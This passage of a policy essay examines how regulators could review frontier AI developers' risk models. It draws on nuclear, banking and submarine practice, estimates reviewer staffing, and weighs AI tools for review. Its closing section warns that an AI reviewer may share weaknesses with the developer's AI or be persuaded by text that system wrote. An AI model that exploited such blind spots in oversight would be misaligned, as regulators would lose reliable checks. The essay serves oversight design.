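Shared failure data could come sooner, since the new laws require developers to report incidents. But each state may end up with only its own small set of confidential reports. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share them through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

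The AI Office can now require access to a model, but to check the developer's analysis of it, a reviewer also needs the test records, the scenarios the developer dropped, and probably a version of the system without its safeguards. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, complains that the most demanding obligations rest on what developers declare about themselves. It asks the EU to build the capacity to verify these claims, including those about test results. Kierans and colleagues warn that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods without regulators seeing them.

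An independent model might be easier to build for AI than for nuclear plants. The NRC needs 67 SPAR models because every plant has different pumps and pipes. But criminals who use AI for ransomware attack the same companies and cause the same kinds of loss whichever developer's system they use. A government institute could keep one model for ransomware, one for biological weapons and so on, and enter each AI system's test results and safeguards into them. It would need to update the models as attackers changed their methods. If a developer's estimate differed from the institute's, reviewers could look for the assumption responsible, as the NRC did with the cracked fuel pipe at V.C. Summer.

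### Developers model, experts audit, regulators decide

Touzet and colleagues surveyed how nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations use risk models. They propose that regulators require AI developers to model their risks, that independent experts audit the models, and that regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. Regulators wouldn't allow the release of a system that exceeded the limits. Touzet and colleagues leave open who would audit the models, who would write the standards, and whether the public would see the results.

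This is close to the American nuclear system, except that an AI regulator would have no deterministic safety margins to rely on if the audit missed a mistake.

Bank supervision suggests one way to make auditing easier. Banks estimate their own losses, but supervisors also make them calculate how they would cope with a fixed scenario, such as a severe recession. An AI regulator could similarly give every developer the same ten attack scenarios. Developers then couldn't leave out an awkward scenario, and reviewers could compare their answers.

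The US Navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight is much stricter and doesn't accept probabilistic risk assessments for certification, because nobody can verify them. It requires evidence such as measurements and tests instead, and it keeps design, control of materials, and manufacturing and testing separate enough that each can be checked independently. AI developers could copy that separation by keeping the people who write the risk model apart from those who run the tests and those who decide on release. That wouldn't replace outside review, but it would give outside reviewers more than one account of the same system.

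A related proposal is for AI developers to write safety cases, as British nuclear operators do. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in which the developer writes the case for a particular use of a system, an internal or outside reviewer examines the case, and the developer's board or a regulator decides. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

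In the illustration, the developer argues that its system has a less than 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people, because the system isn't capable enough to do serious harm. The developer allows for a year of expected improvements in how people use the system. Once improvements exceed that allowance, it has to write a new case. This trigger for another review is clearer than the nuclear distinction between maintaining and upgrading a PRA, provided that somebody measures the improvements.

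Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics say good safety cases are very hard to write or review and bad ones create false confidence. There is little direct evidence on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. Reviewing a safety case probably takes more skill than grading a risk model against a standard, because the developer chooses the form of the argument. A risk model can also supply evidence for a safety case.

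### Whether rivals could review one another

Nuclear peer review works partly because plant operators risk little by showing one another their models. A reviewer gains no competitive advantage from learning how another plant's cooling pumps are wired. AI developers compete much more directly. A thorough AI risk model would describe the abilities of unreleased systems, which could help a rival, and list the attacks that get past their safeguards, which could help a criminal.

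Capture would also be harder to avoid in AI than in nuclear power. A nuclear reviewer can come from any of dozens of plants and may never meet the same team again. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so each would soon be reviewing the companies that had just reviewed it. They could trade lenient reviews, or a company could use a harsh one to delay a competitor's release. Developers might also agree on a low standard that suits them all.

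These objections rule out copying the nuclear arrangement, in which most reviewers work for other operators, but they leave room for outside review. Reviewers could come from universities, government institutes, insurers and security firms, and developers' current employees could be limited to answering technical questions. Reviewers could read sensitive material at the developer's offices, as NRC auditors do with documents that the licensee has not submitted, and publish their assessment of the method without the details of any attack. An auditor paid by the developer would still have a reason to be lenient, so it would be better for the regulator to assign auditors and charge developers a fee.

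Kierans and colleagues suggest that a federal body certify AI developers, and that developers who adopt strict safety documentation get a limit on their legal liability in return. The US has limited nuclear operators' liability for accidents since 1957. A similar limit could persuade AI developers to open up to review voluntarily. But certified developers would lose less from a disaster, so a lenient certifier could leave the public worse off than having no certifier.

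Qualified reviewers are also scarce. The leader of a nuclear review needs ten years of experience in PRA, and hardly anyone has worked on risk models of frontier AI for even five. Most of the cybersecurity experts whom Murray and colleagues approached didn't take part, and a full review would require much more work from them. If eight developers each needed one full review a year, with the usual five to eight reviewers, there would be 40 to 64 places to fill. Early teams would probably have to pair people who know AI systems with people who have reviewed risk models in other industries.

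### How many staff a regulator would need

The NRC's records of staff hours allow a rough estimate. Suppose a regulator oversees eight developers, and each releases a new system every ten weeks, the interval between Anthropic's last two releases. That makes about 40 releases a year. A full review takes 1,424 hours, the median for a TSTF-505 request, and a minor update takes 184 hours, the median for all licence amendments. Each reviewer has 1,500 working hours a year after holidays, training and administration.

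Reviews take much more time when the methods are unsettled. The NRC took 39 months to review Point Beach's move to NFPA 805, while methods for fire PRAs were still in dispute. That is about three times the median for a TSTF-505 request. Calendar time isn't the same as staff time, but a factor of three seems a reasonable guess for both.

| Policy | Hours per year | Reviewers needed | If methods are unsettled |
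|---|---|---|---|
| One full review and four minor ones per developer | 8 × 1,424 + 32 × 184 = 17,280 | 12 | 35 |
| A full review of every release | 40 × 1,424 = 56,960 | 38 | 114 |

These figures cover only the review of developers' analyses. They exclude lawyers, managers, the regulator's own tests and any independent model. They could be too high if AI risk models stay much simpler than nuclear ones, or too low if reviewers have to understand a new kind of ability with each release.

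Most of this wide range depends on choices that governments and developers can influence. Settling the methods and agreeing on which updates need only a minor review would cut the number of people needed from 114 to 12, which would help more than any realistic hiring programme.

The number of reviewers needed depends on the deadline as well as the total hours. If a full review with unsettled methods takes 4,272 hours and has to finish within ten weeks, it needs 11 people working on it full time. If three developers released systems at about the same time, the reviews would need 33 people.

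The AI Office had more than 140 staff in mid-2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. While methods are unsettled, the unit could just about manage one full review per developer if almost all its staff stopped testing models and investigating incidents. It could not fully review every release. Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to expand its enforcement team from 36 people to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). A team of 160 could handle even the most demanding case in the table and still have some people for other work.

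At the start of 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had over 150 staff and the AI Office had about 85, according to Voss, a member of the European Parliament. AISI also began with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, and at least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. AISI probably has the people to review risk models, but it was set up to research and test AI systems rather than to license them. The AI Office has the legal powers but fewer specialists.

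The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is harder to compare by headcount, because it can draw on the staff of the larger standards agency it belongs to. The government set it up in its present form in 2025 to test AI systems under voluntary agreements with developers. It could write a standard for risk models and train reviewers, roughly as the engineering societies and owners' groups did for nuclear plants, but it would need a new law before it could refuse a release.

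If the EU, New York, Illinois and Britain each reviewed the same risk model, they would need several times as many scarce specialists as a single shared review would. One government could lead each review and share the results, and the others could concentrate on questions specific to their own laws.

### Letting AI do part of the review

AI tools could do much of the routine checking. They could trace each number in a risk model back to its source, look for scenarios that appear in one developer's model but not another's, and rerun the calculations with different assumptions. They could also test the developer's safeguards with thousands of attacks. If reviewers spend half their hours on this work and AI cuts that time by 80%, the total falls by 40%, and the review would need 21 reviewers instead of the 35 in the table.

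The main risk is that the AI systems used to write and check a risk model share a weakness. If a developer and a reviewer used the same system, the review might repeat the mistakes in the risk model and make people more confident in them. The simulated experts in the ransomware study show that an AI system's answers can be plausible but far from those of human experts.

A regulator could measure how much an AI reviewer adds by having people and the tool review the same model separately. Suppose people find 20 serious defects and the tool finds 15, including 10 that people also found. The tool has found half of the defects that people found, plus 5 that they missed. If it also finds half of the defects that people miss, then people missed 10, and about 5 remain undetected. But if people and the tool tend to overlook the same things, the tool may find only a quarter of the defects that people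 miss, which would leave about 15 undetected. The regulator could test which estimate is closer by planting known defects in a practice model, including some of the kinds that human reviewers usually miss.

The regulator should also choose an AI tool from a different developer than the one under review, and run it on the regulator's own computers so that the reviewed developer's secrets don't reach a competitor. People should still decide which scenarios are plausible and whether a safeguard would hold against a determined attacker, because the developer's own AI system may have written part of the risk model, and text that persuades people may persuade another AI system just as well.
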